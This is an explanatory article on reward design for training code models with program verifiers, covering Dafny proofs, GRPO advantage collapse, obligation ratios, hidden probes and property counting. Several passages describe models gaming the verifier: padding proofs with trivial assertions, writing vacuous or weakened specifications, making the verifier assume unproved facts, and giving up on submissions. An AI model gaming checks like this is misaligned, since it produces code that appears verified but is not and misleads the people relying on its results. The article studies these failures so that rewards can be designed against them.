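# Partial credit from program verifiers: rewarding proved obligations, passing properties and near misses

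## What a verifier reports, and why a pass-or-fail reward is hard to learn from

Program verification uses logic to show that a program does what it should on every possible input. Testing, which is more common, checks the program's outputs on selected inputs, so it misses faults that appear only on other inputs. A verifier takes the code and a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and tries to prove that the code meets the specification.

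Developers train language models to write code partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The check is usually a set of unit tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a verifier, because a program can pass tests and still be wrong on inputs they leave out. But the verifier's verdict is only pass or fail, and on hard tasks almost every attempt gets the same verdict. Researchers disagree about whether to reward partial results instead, and about which ones to reward.

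### A loop and its proof

The method below adds up the integers from 0 to n−1. Its language is Dafny, which has a built-in verifier.

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n*(n-1)/2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i*(i-1)/2
  {
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. A precondition (`requires`) restricts the inputs, and a postcondition (`ensures`) states what must be true when the method returns. The precondition is needed here because for n = −1 the loop would never start and the method would return 0, while the formula gives 1. The assignments and the loop are the implementation. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations, which are hints for the verifier that have no effect when the program runs. Other proof annotations include intermediate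 assertions, termination measures (quantities that shrink with every pass of a loop) and uses of lemmas.

A proof shows only that a program meets the specification it was checked against. If the postcondition of `Sum` were just s ≥ 0, the method would still verify, and so would one that always returns 7. Any implementation satisfies the postcondition `true`, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecRL*.

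The verifier cannot check the loop by running it, since n has no upper limit. It uses induction, with the loop invariant as the induction hypothesis: a condition that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The rule comes from Hoare logic, a system for reasoning about programs:

$$\frac{P \Rightarrow I \qquad \{I \land B\}\; S\; \{I\} \qquad (I \land \neg B) \Rightarrow Q}{\{P\}\ \text{while } B \text{ do } S\ \{Q\}}$$

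P is what is true just before the loop, I the invariant, B the loop condition, S the loop body and Q the postcondition. The notation {X} S {Y} means that if X is true before S runs and S finishes, Y is true afterwards. The three claims above the line are proof obligations, or verification conditions. If all three are true, the claim below the line follows. The invariant is true when the loop starts, and each pass keeps it true, so it is true after any number of passes. When the loop stops, B is false, and I and the negation of B together imply Q.

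For `Sum`, the invariant is "i is between 0 and n, and s = i(i−1)/2".

On entry to the loop, i = 0 and s = 0. The bounds become 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which the precondition guarantees, and the formula gives 0·(−1)/2 = 0, which equals s.

*Preservation.* Suppose the invariant is true and i < n, so the body runs. The new sum is s + i = i(i−1)/2 + i = i(i+1)/2, and the new counter is i + 1. Putting i + 1 into the formula gives (i+1)i/2, the same number. Since i was below n, the new counter is at most n.

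When the loop exits, i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i = n, and s = i(i−1)/2 becomes s = n(n−1)/2, which is the postcondition.

This rule applies to loops that stop, so Dafny adds an obligation to prove termination. Here n − i falls by one with each pass, and the loop ends when it reaches zero. Dafny also splits the other obligations into smaller checks. According to the Dafny reference manual, every `invariant` line yields one check before the loop and another at the end of the body, and every `ensures` line yields a check wherever the method returns. This method therefore produces at least six checks: four for the invariant lines, one for the postcondition and one for termination.

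### Proved, refuted or unknown

The verifier sends the negation of each obligation to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The formula may involve integers, arrays and other data. For the exit obligation of `Sum`, the solver looks for integers with 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = i(i−1)/2 and i ≥ n, but s ≠ n(n−1)/2.

If the solver proves that no such values exist, the obligation holds in every case, and the verifier has discharged it. If the solver finds such values, the obligation fails for them, and the verifier can report them as a counterexample. The solver may also stop without an answer or run out of time, leaving the result unknown.

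Swapping the two lines in the loop body, so that i grows before the addition, is enough to produce a refutation. A pass through the loop that starts with n = 1, i = 0 and s = 0 now ends with i = 1 and s = 1, but the invariant requires s = 0. This counterexample corresponds to a real run, since the faulty method returns 1 for n = 1 instead of 0.

A verifier can report a counterexample even when the program is correct. Suppose we restore the loop body and weaken the first invariant line to 0 ≤ i. The exit obligation now fails for n = 3, i = 4, s = 6. With these values the loop has stopped and the invariant holds, since 6 = 4·3/2, but the postcondition requires s = 3. No run of the method with n = 3 reaches i = 4, so the code and specification are correct, but the invariant is too weak to complete the proof. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*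 (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a C program for which ChatGPT-4o supplied the invariants. Each invariant was true, but none put an upper bound on the loop counter, so they did not imply the final assertion.

In practice, the line between "refuted" and "unknown" is blurred. According to the Dafny manual, when a formula contains quantifiers such as "for every k", the solver usually returns "unknown" along with values it could not rule out. Dafny also labels these values a counterexample, although they may not violate the claim. An "unknown" result doesn't mean the program is wrong, either. The solver relies on incomplete search rules and some randomness, so a proof that succeeded yesterday can time out after a harmless edit; the manual's word for such a proof is "brittle". Anyone designing a reward has to decide how to count these cases. Ma and colleagues limit each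 Dafny run to 30 seconds and treat a timeout as a failure to verify, so a "fail" can mean a wrong program, a missing hint, or a true claim that the solver did not prove in time.

Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Nagini (for Python) are deductive verifiers. They derive obligations from the program text and its annotations and prove them without stepping through executions. A model checker, in its basic form, starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it has covered all reachable states or found a violation. It needs no invariant for `Sum`, but the user has to cap n, say at 10, to keep the number of states finite, and the result then covers inputs only up to that cap. (More elaborate model checkers lift the cap with abstraction, or with invariants that they find themselves.) When a model checker finds a violation, it returns the run that leads there from an initial state,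 so it would not report the state with n = 3 and i = 4, which is unreachable. A deductive verifier reports a proof step that it could not complete, which may or may not reflect a fault in the code.

### What comes with the verdict

The exit status of a verifier run is a single bit, but the accompanying messages contain much more information. In the environment that Ma and colleagues built, a failed run returns the category, source location and verifier message for each unmet obligation. The five categories are postconditions, preconditions at the point of a call, safety (such as array bounds or division by zero), loop invariants, and termination.

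In one of their logged episodes, the verifier's messages changed across three failed attempts that a pass-or-fail reward would score the same. The task was to annotate a method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. In its first attempt, the model claimed that the counter of matches never exceeds one, which is false when the key repeats. The verifier reported that it could not prove the postcondition and that the loop did not maintain the claimed bound. The model then removed the bound and added an invariant that tied the method's answer to the counter, which left only the failed postcondition. In the third attempt, the only failure was an assertion that the model itself had inserted. The fourth attempt verified after the model added an assertion that, at the end of the loop, the part of the array up to i is the whole array.

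The messages need careful reading, however, because they identify the obligation that failed, which may be some way from the cause. In the first two attempts, the postcondition error pointed to the line with the method's opening brace, where nothing was wrong. The table shows what a deductive verifier would report on five attempts at `Sum`, an example of how loosely a reported failure can be connected to its cause.

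| Attempt at `Sum` | Failures in the report | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| A brace is missing | Syntax error; no obligation reaches the solver | 0 |
| Correct code, no invariants | Postcondition | 0 |
| Correct code, upper bound i ≤ n missing | Postcondition | 0 |
| Both invariants present, lines of the loop body swapped | Preservation of s = i(i−1)/2 | 0 |
| The method as printed above | None | 1 |

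An attempt with no proof and one that is missing half a line produce the same error message. In the swapped version, the postcondition passes even though the method returns a wrong answer for every n above zero, because the verifier assumes the invariant holds at the loop exit whether or not the body preserves it. Li and colleagues describe the same arrangement in Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, where each verification condition is a separate obligation and the tool assumes its premises. Similarly, when Dafny searches for further failures, it turns a failed assertion into an assumption and queries the solver again. A proved obligation is therefore only known to hold if the others do. This is harmless when every obligation is proved, but in a partial result some of the others may be false.

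### Why a group of identical failures teaches nothing

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is a number that scores a response. A pass-or-fail reward is 1 for complete verification and 0 otherwise, while a graded reward can give different scores to different failures.

Both Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task the method samples a group of G responses from the policy and scores them with rewards r₁ to r_G. It then computes an advantage for each response, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

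$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward and use that prediction as the baseline. GRPO uses the group mean instead.

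Suppose four attempts at `Sum` receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the attempt that verified gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The policy update then makes the verified attempt more likely and the failed attempts less likely.

Now suppose that all four fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, and to avoid dividing zero by zero, implementations add a small constant ε to the denominator. Each advantage is then 0/ε = 0. The contribution of the group to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, is a sum in which each attempt's term carries its advantage as a factor:

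$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q) = 0$$

where π_θ(y_i | q) is the probability that the policy gives to response y_i for task q. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, take the name of this effect for their title. Nothing in the derivation depends on the reward being 0. Any common value c gives c − c = 0, so a group in which every attempt succeeds teaches nothing either, though in that case there was less left to learn. Ma and colleagues also add a penalty for drifting away from the initial model, and in their setup a group of identical failures contributes only a pull back towards where training began.

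On hard tasks, every attempt in a group usually fails. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, all eight attempts in a group fail about 92 percent of the time. The verifier checks all eight and may show that one is a single invariant short of a proof, but they all get the same pass-or-fail reward, so subtracting the group's mean reward leaves zero for each.

With a graded reward, the policy can learn from a group of attempts even if none of them is a complete proof. If four failed attempts score 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, the mean is 1/3 and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the partial credit and keeps only the relative spacing of the scores within the group. If the scores are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, the best attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 (as long as ε is much smaller than the differences between the scores), the same as a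 complete proof among three failures would get. In a group without a complete proof, GRPO therefore moves the policy towards whatever scored highest as strongly as it would towards a proof.

When every attempt in a group fails, the advantage is zero because each reward is compared with the group mean, so another fix is to change the comparison. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with a fixed reference, making the advantage 2r − 1, or +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A group of failures then has a gradient, which on average raises the chance that at least one of G attempts succeeds. He et al. instead include artificial reward values when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, which gives every attempt in an all-failed group the same negative advantage. Both methods restore a training signal, but they give a program that nearly verifies the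 same negative advantage as one with a missing brace.

Researchers have addressed the problem in four ways. Some reward an attempt for the weighted share of a task's fixed proof obligations that it proves, called the obligation ratio. Others divide the specification into separate properties and count how many hold. A third group uses counterexamples to measure how wrong a program is. A fourth rewards only complete proofs, because a model can learn to collect partial credit without ever finishing a proof. This group looks for the missing signal in the choice of tasks, the number of attempts or the standard of comparison.

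## The case for rewarding the share of proof obligations proved

When a proof attempt fails, the verifier has usually proved some of the obligations already, and its report lists the ones it could not prove. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't use this list. Ma and colleagues use it to give partial credit. A program earns the weighted share of the task's proof obligations that the verifier proves, plus a large bonus if the whole program verifies.

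Proponents argue that since a program verifies when the verifier has discharged every obligation, the obligations are parts of what training is meant to produce, and an attempt that discharges more of them should have less left to do. The reward requires neither hand-labelled intermediate steps nor a second model to estimate how good an attempt looks. A learned estimate is only approximate, and a policy trained against one drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct. Computing the reward also takes up little of the training time. In the largest runs, a training step on Dafny programs takes about an hour, and computing the rewards, including every verifier call, takes roughly a sixth of that.

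In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Max Tan uses a cruder form of partial credit, giving some reward to Dafny code that builds but does not verify. This reward separates a program with a missing brace from one that the verifier can check, but it cannot rank two programs that both build. Tan also warns that a rising average reward may reflect more valid Dafny rather than more proofs. The obligation ratio is meant to rank the programs that build, and much of its design is meant to stop a model from choosing its own obligations.

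### Two tasks, five categories

Ma and colleagues build their training tasks from programs that already verify. In *annotation repair*, the model receives the specification and a correct implementation, and must write the missing proof annotations. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and must write both the code and the proof. In both tasks, the model must return the specification unchanged. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the messages, revise and submit, and its best submission from the episode is kept.

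The five categories of failure carry different weights in the two tasks.

| Category | What the verifier has to prove | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | The guarantees of a method or lemma hold when it returns | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precondition | A caller has established what the called method requires | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | No index out of range, null dereference, division by zero or similar fault | 0.50 | 0.25 |
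| Invariant | Loop invariants hold on entry and after each pass; data types keep their own invariants | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | Some measure shrinks with every pass or recursive call | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For Nagini programs, the safety category also includes permissions. Nagini accepts code that reads or writes a list only if the proof shows that the code has permission to do so, and many of its error messages are about missing permissions.

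The weights depend on the purpose of each task. Code generation tests whether the model can write a program that meets its postconditions, and invariants are a means to that end. In annotation repair, the implementation is known to be correct, so a postcondition fails only because an invariant is missing or wrong, and the task is to find the right invariants. According to Ma and colleagues, equal weights could let a program score well on the easy obligations while the hard one remained unproved.

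Each failure counts under the kind of obligation that the verifier reports. If a weak loop invariant causes a postcondition to fail, the failure counts under postconditions, even though the fix is to strengthen the invariant. This keeps the score consistent with the messages that the model receives. Failures that fit none of the five categories, such as an unproved assertion that the model added, go into a leftover category with the same weight as safety.

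### From counts to a ratio

Before an episode begins, the environment runs the verifier on the program that the task supplies and counts the obligations that it leaves open in each category. For code generation, the supplied program is the specification with the implementation removed. For annotation repair, it is the correct implementation with the annotations removed, which Ma and colleagues call the stripped program. The verifier checks each obligation separately, so that one failure cannot hide another. (Dafny has an attribute, `{:isolate_assertions}`, that makes it check every assertion in a definition on its own instead of sending them to the solver together.)

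Call the count for category c N_c. When the model submits a program, the environment repeats the check and counts the failures in the same category, e_c. The score for the category is

$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\; N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

and the obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over C, the set of categories in which the task has something to prove:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{c\in C} w_c\, r_c, \qquad \text{where } W = \sum_{c\in C} w_c$$

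Suppose a repair task has two open postconditions, one open array-bounds check and four open invariant obligations. A submission fails one postcondition and one invariant obligation. Its category scores are 1/2 for postconditions, 1 for safety and 3/4 for invariants, and with the repair weights

$$\Omega = \frac{0.5\cdot\tfrac12 + 0.25\cdot 1 + 1\cdot\tfrac34}{0.5 + 0.25 + 1} = \frac{1.25}{1.75} \approx 0.71$$

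The score leaves out preconditions and termination because this task has no open obligations in those categories. Leaving out empty categories keeps the scale the same across tasks, so a program without loops neither gains nor loses credit for invariants it does not need.

Averaging within each category first limits how much reward a model can get from many easy obligations. If a submission passes all 20 safety checks in a code-generation task but fails the one postcondition, a plain count would give it 20/21, or 0.95, while the obligation ratio gives it 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

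N_c counts only the obligations that the supplied program leaves unproved, so a model that returns the stripped program unchanged gets N_c failures in every category and a ratio of 0. It gets no credit for obligations the verifier could prove without its help. The maximum in the formula keeps the ratio from going negative when a submission has more than N_c failures. For example, a model that adds five false invariants to a task with two invariant obligations gets 0 for that category instead of −1.5. If a program does not compile, the verifier never reaches the obligations and reports no failures, so the formula would give a ratio of 1. Ma and colleagues set the ratio to 0 in that case.

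### Why the count comes from the task

A simpler ratio would divide the number of obligations proved by the number that the verifier reports for the submitted program. Researchers already use this ratio to evaluate annotations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compares annotations for C programs from two conventional tools and three language models. It measures the average percentage of proof obligations that Frama-C proves. *AutoFraming* (2026), a method for working out which memory a C function may change, reports the same fraction to check that its stricter annotations have not weakened the rest of the contract.

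The simple ratio is hard to interpret as an evaluation metric because annotations create goals as well as helping to prove them. Two sets of annotations for the same program can have different denominators, and a set with fewer claims has fewer goals that can fail. The ratio would be worse as a reward, since a model in training can learn to control the denominator. In Dafny, every `assert` is a goal and every `invariant` line counts as two, so a model can raise the ratio by adding any number of provable goals.

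`Sum`, the method from the previous section that adds up the integers below n, shows the effect. Without annotations, the verifier proves that the loop terminates but cannot prove the postcondition, so it proves one of two goals. The table shows how both ratios change with the program. The last column always uses the count from the stripped program, which has one unproved postcondition.

| Version of `Sum` | Goals proved / reported | Simple ratio | Ratio with fixed count |
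|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 1 / 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Eight copies of `assert 1 + 1 == 2` added | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Four copies of `invariant true` added | 9 / 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Both real invariants, upper bound i ≤ n missing | 5 / 6 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Both real invariants, complete | 6 / 6 | 1.00 | 1 |

Under the simple ratio, an attempt padded with eight pointless assertions scores higher than a proof that lacks half a line. With 98 of them, the ratio would be 0.99. In a group of failed attempts, GRPO would then make the policy more likely to add such assertions.

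The simple ratio also discourages honest attempts. If a model adds a true invariant that the solver cannot yet prove, the failing goal lowers the ratio, and deleting the invariant restores it. Ma and colleagues never count a submission's own annotations as obligations, only as tools for proving the fixed ones. An invariant that is always true therefore earns no reward by itself, and adding an invariant helps the model only if it helps to prove something the task asked for.

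This concern has arisen in practice when models write their own specifications. In *Re:Form* (2025), Yan, Che and colleagues rewarded a model when Dafny could verify the specifications it had written for a given program, and the model learned to write weak specifications that verified trivially. Huang and colleagues, who also train a model to write specifications, give zero reward to vacuous clauses such as `ensures true`, because a vacuous specification that verifies can outscore a meaningful one that fails, and a policy that settles on vacuous clauses may need many updates to recover. A fixed count removes the need to recognise trivial clauses, which a rule like theirs depends on, but it requires somebody to supply the specification first.

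### Hidden probes

The fixed count removes the reward for padding, but in the `Sum` table it also gives 0 to the attempt that is missing only half a line. The stripped program leaves only its postcondition unproved, and with a single obligation the ratio can be only 0 or 1. The specification of `Sum` defines what the method returns, but not what must be true halfway through the loop, which the model has to work out.

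For annotation repair, Ma and colleagues fill this gap with hidden probes. Each task comes from a program with a known proof. They record every annotation in that proof and its place in the program, and hide the list from the model. When the model submits, the environment inserts each recorded annotation at its original place as an assertion, and the verifier tries to prove it from the model's own annotations. If the verifier succeeds, the submission has established at least as much at that point as the reference proof does. Each probe counts as an obligation in its own category, such as invariants, and the probes are the same for every submission.

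Suppose both invariant lines of `Sum` become probes and the verifier checks them at the top of the loop, before the test i < n. The task now has one postcondition and two invariant obligations. An attempt with no annotations and the attempt that lacks i ≤ n produce the same error message, but they get different scores. The first fails all three obligations and scores 0. The second proves the probe about the sum but fails the postcondition and the probe about the bounds, so its ratio is (0.5·0 + 1·½)/1.5, or 0.33.

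If the environment inserted each reference invariant as another invariant of the loop, it would spoil the measurement, because the verifier may assume an invariant while checking that an iteration preserves it. For example, a version of `Sum` might have `invariant true` as its only annotation, and the environment might add the reference line s = i(i−1)/2 as a second invariant. The line holds on entry, where both sides are 0. By assuming it at the start of an iteration, the verifier can show that it holds at the end. The probe then passes, although the model contributed nothing. If the environment also adds the line about the bounds, the postcondition follows too, so the reference proof has completed the model's proof.

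The environment tests each probe as an isolated assertion, so a probe cannot support the postcondition or another probe. At the top of the loop, the verifier discards the values of i and s, since earlier passes may have changed them, and keeps only the facts given by the model's invariants. If the only invariant is `true`, i and s could have any value, and the probe fails.

Ma and colleagues tested both constructions on programs whose only annotations were deliberately vacuous invariants. When these were inserted as invariants, most of the programs passed, so a model could have earned most of the credit without writing a meaningful annotation. When they were inserted as isolated assertions, the programs passed about a third as often, which still gives undeserved credit to at least one in six.

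These leftovers exist because some reference annotations follow from the code and the specification alone. For example, an assertion that n ≥ 0 inside `Sum` restates the precondition. Ma and colleagues therefore run every probe against the stripped program before training and discard those that pass, a step they call baseline filtering. Vacuous invariants give the verifier no more information than the stripped program does, so this filter should catch most of what the isolated assertions let through.

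On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs with specifications and proofs, baseline filtering removed roughly two thirds of the annotations. People who write proofs evidently include many annotations that the verifier does not need. The reference proofs contain an average of 3.0 loop invariants and 3.6 separate assertions, but the counts vary widely. The median program has two invariants and no assertions, while one program has 64 invariants. After filtering, most DafnyBench repair tasks have no probes left, so their score depends on the obligations from the specification and the bonus for full verification. The remaining probes belong mostly to the tasks with difficult proofs, where a pass-or-fail reward would be most likely to give every attempt zero.

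The reward is therefore less finely graded than the formula suggests. In a repair task with no probes and one open postcondition, the ratio can only be 0 or 1, as with a pass-or-fail verdict. Code generation never uses probes, because a model that writes its own loop may need different invariants from the reference, and the task supplies no reference proof to compare with. Its ratio depends only on the specification, and the median DafnyBench specification has two postconditions. If those are the only open obligations, the ratio can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The second training set, SWE-Proof, pairs real issues from Python projects with Nagini programs that describe the behaviour each fix requires. Its median specification has eight postconditions and four preconditions, so the ratio can take more values.

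Probes also measure agreement with one particular proof. If a program has two very different proofs, half of the second may establish nothing that the first needs, so a model halfway through the second would get no credit from the probes. Completing the second proof is still safe, because the verification bonus outweighs anything the probes can take away.

### The whole score

The ratio is one of four terms in the score s of a submission:

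$$s = \Omega - 1.0\cdot[\text{audit failed}] - 3.0\cdot[\text{proof check failed}] + 2.0\cdot[\text{verified and intact}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The second and third terms come from the integrity audit, which checks for a changed specification and for anything the program makes the verifier assume instead of prove. A program earns the bonus only if it verifies and passes the audit. Because Ω lies between 0 and 1, the constants divide submissions into separate bands.

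| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verifies, specification unchanged, nothing assumed | 2 to 3 |
| Does not verify, but passes the audit | 0 to 1 |
| Verifies only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| The model never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Tells the verifier to assume something unproved | −2 or less |

A verified program scores at least 2 and a partial proof at most 1, so a complete proof that differs from the reference still ranks above every failed attempt. For example, in a repair task with one postcondition and two probes, a submission might verify without satisfying either probe. Its ratio would be 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, which is lower than the 0.67 for a failed attempt that satisfied both probes. The bonus of 2 for verifying raises its score to 2.33.

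The penalties are needed because a program that verifies after the model has weakened its specification may have a ratio of 1. If the reward only withheld the bonus, that program would score as well as the best honest failure. Subtracting 1 lowers its score to 0 or below. An unchecked assumption can discharge every obligation at once, and the penalty of 3 lowers the score to −2 even when the ratio is 1.

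Submitting nothing scores −1.5, between the scores for the two kinds of cheating, because without a penalty the share of episodes with no submission climbs over the first twenty training steps, according to Ma and colleagues. Most submissions score close to 0 early in training, so the model would lose nothing by giving up if that also scored 0. With the penalty, any honest attempt scores higher than no submission. The model also loses 0.25 when it resubmits an identical program or takes no valid action in a turn, with a cap on the total of these smaller deductions.

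For code generation, the environment scores each submission twice. A separate model, which Ma and colleagues trained on annotation repair and then froze, replaces the submitted program's annotations with its own. The verifier and the audit check both versions, and the episode keeps the higher score, so poor annotations from the second model can't lower the policy's reward. Without this rule, training would favour programs that are easy for a weak model to annotate.

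### One repair episode, scored

In the episode from the previous section, the model needed four attempts to annotate a method that decides whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The logged obligation ratios were 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 1.0, with two hidden probes also recorded. One open postcondition and two invariant obligations, combined with the repair weights, reproduce all four ratios.

| Attempt | Postcondition | Invariant obligations | Obligation ratio | Score |
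|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not proved | 1 of 2 | (0.5·0 + 1·½)/1.5 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | not proved | 2 of 2 | (0.5·0 + 1·1)/1.5 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | no failure reported | 2 of 2 | (0.5·1 + 1·1)/1.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | proved | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The second attempt added the invariant that ties the method's answer to its counter of matches. That link is probably the probe that failed the first time. If so, the increase from 0.33 to 0.67 rewards the discovery of an invariant that the proof needs. The ratio was designed to measure this kind of progress, which the verifier's verdict cannot show.

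The step from 0.67 to 1.0 is less clear. After the second attempt, the verifier needed only one more fact, that the part of the array up to i is the whole array once the loop has finished. The model did not supply this fact until the fourth attempt. In the third, it instead asserted that the counter equals the number of matches in the whole array. The verifier could not prove this assertion, but Dafny assumes an assertion even after failing to prove it, and the verifier used it to prove the postcondition. The failed assertion was the model's own and not one of the task's obligations, so it did not lower the ratio, which reached 1.0 while the proof was still incomplete.

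The third attempt may still have been useful, because it moved the error from the postcondition to a simpler statement about the counter, and the next turn's reasoning began from there. But the gap in the proof was the same as before, and the attempt earned the extra 0.33 for moving it. The third and fourth attempts have equal ratios, and the bonus accounts for the difference between their scores of 1.0 and 3.0.

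Ma and colleagues describe three of the four turns as rewarded improvements. The model receives the score after each turn as feedback, but in training each episode earns a single reward, that of its best submission minus any deductions. They avoid rewarding individual turns because doing so teaches the model to pad its episodes with unproductive ones. This episode comes from the held-out evaluation. In training, it would have earned 3.0 regardless of how the first three attempts scored.

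The intermediate ratios matter when episodes end at different stages. If four training episodes on this task stop after the first, second, third and fourth attempts respectively, their rewards are 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 3.0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about −0.88, −0.56, −0.24 and +1.69. The graded reward changes little here, since a pass-or-fail reward would also push the policy towards the complete proof and away from the rest. But if an attempt that scores 0 replaces the complete proof, all four attempts fail, and a pass-or-fail reward would give each an advantage of zero. The graded rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy moves most strongly towards the attempt that found both invariants and was one fact short of a complete proof.

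## The case for counting the properties that hold

The obligation ratio scores an attempt on the pieces into which a verifier splits a proof. In another scheme, people choose the pieces by writing the requirements as a list of separate properties. They check each property and reward a program for the number that hold, so a score of 4 out of 5 means that the program meets four of its five requirements.

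A count of the properties that hold is easier to interpret than a partial proof, in which a proved obligation may depend on others that are false. A model checker tests each property against the whole program. If it finds that two processes never write to a file at the same time, that result stands even if every other property fails. Counting properties also requires no reference proof, because a model checker works without annotations.

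Most work on counting the properties that hold concerns controllers, protocols and other systems that run indefinitely. These systems have no final output for a postcondition to describe, so their properties describe behaviour over time.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Both kinds apply to an arbiter, a circuit that shares one data bus between two clients. Client 0 turns on the signal req₀ to request the bus, and the arbiter turns on gnt₀ to grant it. Client 1 has its own pair of signals. Each client keeps its request on until it gets a grant, then turns the request off.

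| Requirement | Kind | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The two clients never have a grant at the same time | Safety | □¬(gnt₀ ∧ gnt₁) |
| Client 0 has a grant only while it is requesting one | Safety | □(gnt₀ → req₀) |
| Client 1 has a grant only while it is requesting one | Safety | □(gnt₁ → req₁) |
| Neither client has a grant in the first cycle | Safety | ¬gnt₀ ∧ ¬gnt₁ |
| Every request eventually gets a grant | Liveness | □(req₀ → ◇gnt₀) ∧ □(req₁ → ◇gnt₁) |

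The formulas are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". A formula with neither operator describes the first moment of the run.

A finite run is enough to violate a safety property. One cycle with both grants on breaks the first requirement, whatever happens afterwards. No finite run can violate the liveness property, because the missing grant could still arrive in the next cycle, so the counterexample has to be infinite. A model checker reports it as a path into a loop where the grant never arrives.

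### Evolving programs against a list of properties

Researchers used property counts to guide program search long before using them to train language models. Genetic programming makes random changes to candidate programs and keeps those with the highest score, called fitness. Fitness usually comes from test cases, but Johnson (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, used the number of temporal-logic statements that a candidate satisfied.

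Johnson evolved controllers for a vending machine. The search began with a single-state controller, made 20 altered copies in each generation, and kept the copy that satisfied the most statements. Some statements were easier versions of others, to give the search intermediate steps. For example, one required that the machine can reset after serving coffee, and another that it must reset.

On a machine that sells only coffee, 25 of 30 runs satisfied all eight statements, and the other five satisfied seven. Johnson then added tea, at a price of two coins, and used a list of 17 statements. The count guided the search to satisfy most of them, but none of the 30 runs satisfied all 17. The average was 14, and seven runs stopped at 16.

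A weakness of a plain count is that each property earns full credit or none. *Model Checking-Based Genetic Programming with an Application to Mutual Exclusion* (Katz and Peled, 2008) introduced grades within each property. Their task was to evolve code that prevents two processes from simultaneously entering a critical section, such as an update to shared data. A scheduler decides which process moves next, and the grade depends on how much an adversarial scheduler would have to do to violate the property.

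| Result for one property | Score |
|---|---|
| No run satisfies it | 0 |
| The program can reach a state from which a violation is unavoidable | 70 |
| A violation is always avoidable, and happens only if the scheduler makes bad choices forever | 80 |
| Every run satisfies it | 100 |

Katz and Peled chose the scores so that two partly satisfied properties, which together earn at least 140, outscore one that holds completely. A program's fitness is its average score over all properties, minus 0.1 for every node in its syntax tree, a penalty that discourages useless code.

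In one successful run, an intermediate program had a fitness of 94.34 on seven properties, but one process could wait forever if the scheduler kept favouring the other. The score matches an average of 97.14, from six properties at 100 and one at 80, minus 2.8 for the program's 28 nodes. A plain count would score this program 6/7, with no credit for the property it partly satisfies. Two more mutations turned it into a complete solution similar to Dekker's classic mutual exclusion algorithm.

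Katz and Peled tried three versions of the task. The search found a complete solution in 40 percent of runs on the easiest version and in 6 and 7 percent on the other two. Runs tested about 157,000 to 282,000 programs on average, depending on the version. Some rediscovered Peterson's algorithm, another textbook solution. All three experiments used the graded fitness, so these rates do not measure how much the grades improved on a plain count.

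### From driving instructions to preference pairs

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used property counts to train a language model. They asked Llama 2, in its version with 7 billion parameters, for instructions on driving tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. People usually rank such answers for training. Yang and colleagues ranked them with a model checker, which first required a way to turn text into something it could check:

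1. The language model writes the task as numbered steps in English.
2. A second prompt asks it to rephrase the steps with a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A parser converts the steps into a controller, a finite automaton with one state per step. Its transitions depend on the observations.
4. The program combines the controller with a model of the road, in which lights change and cars and pedestrians come and go. The result, called a product automaton, contains every way in which the two can interact.
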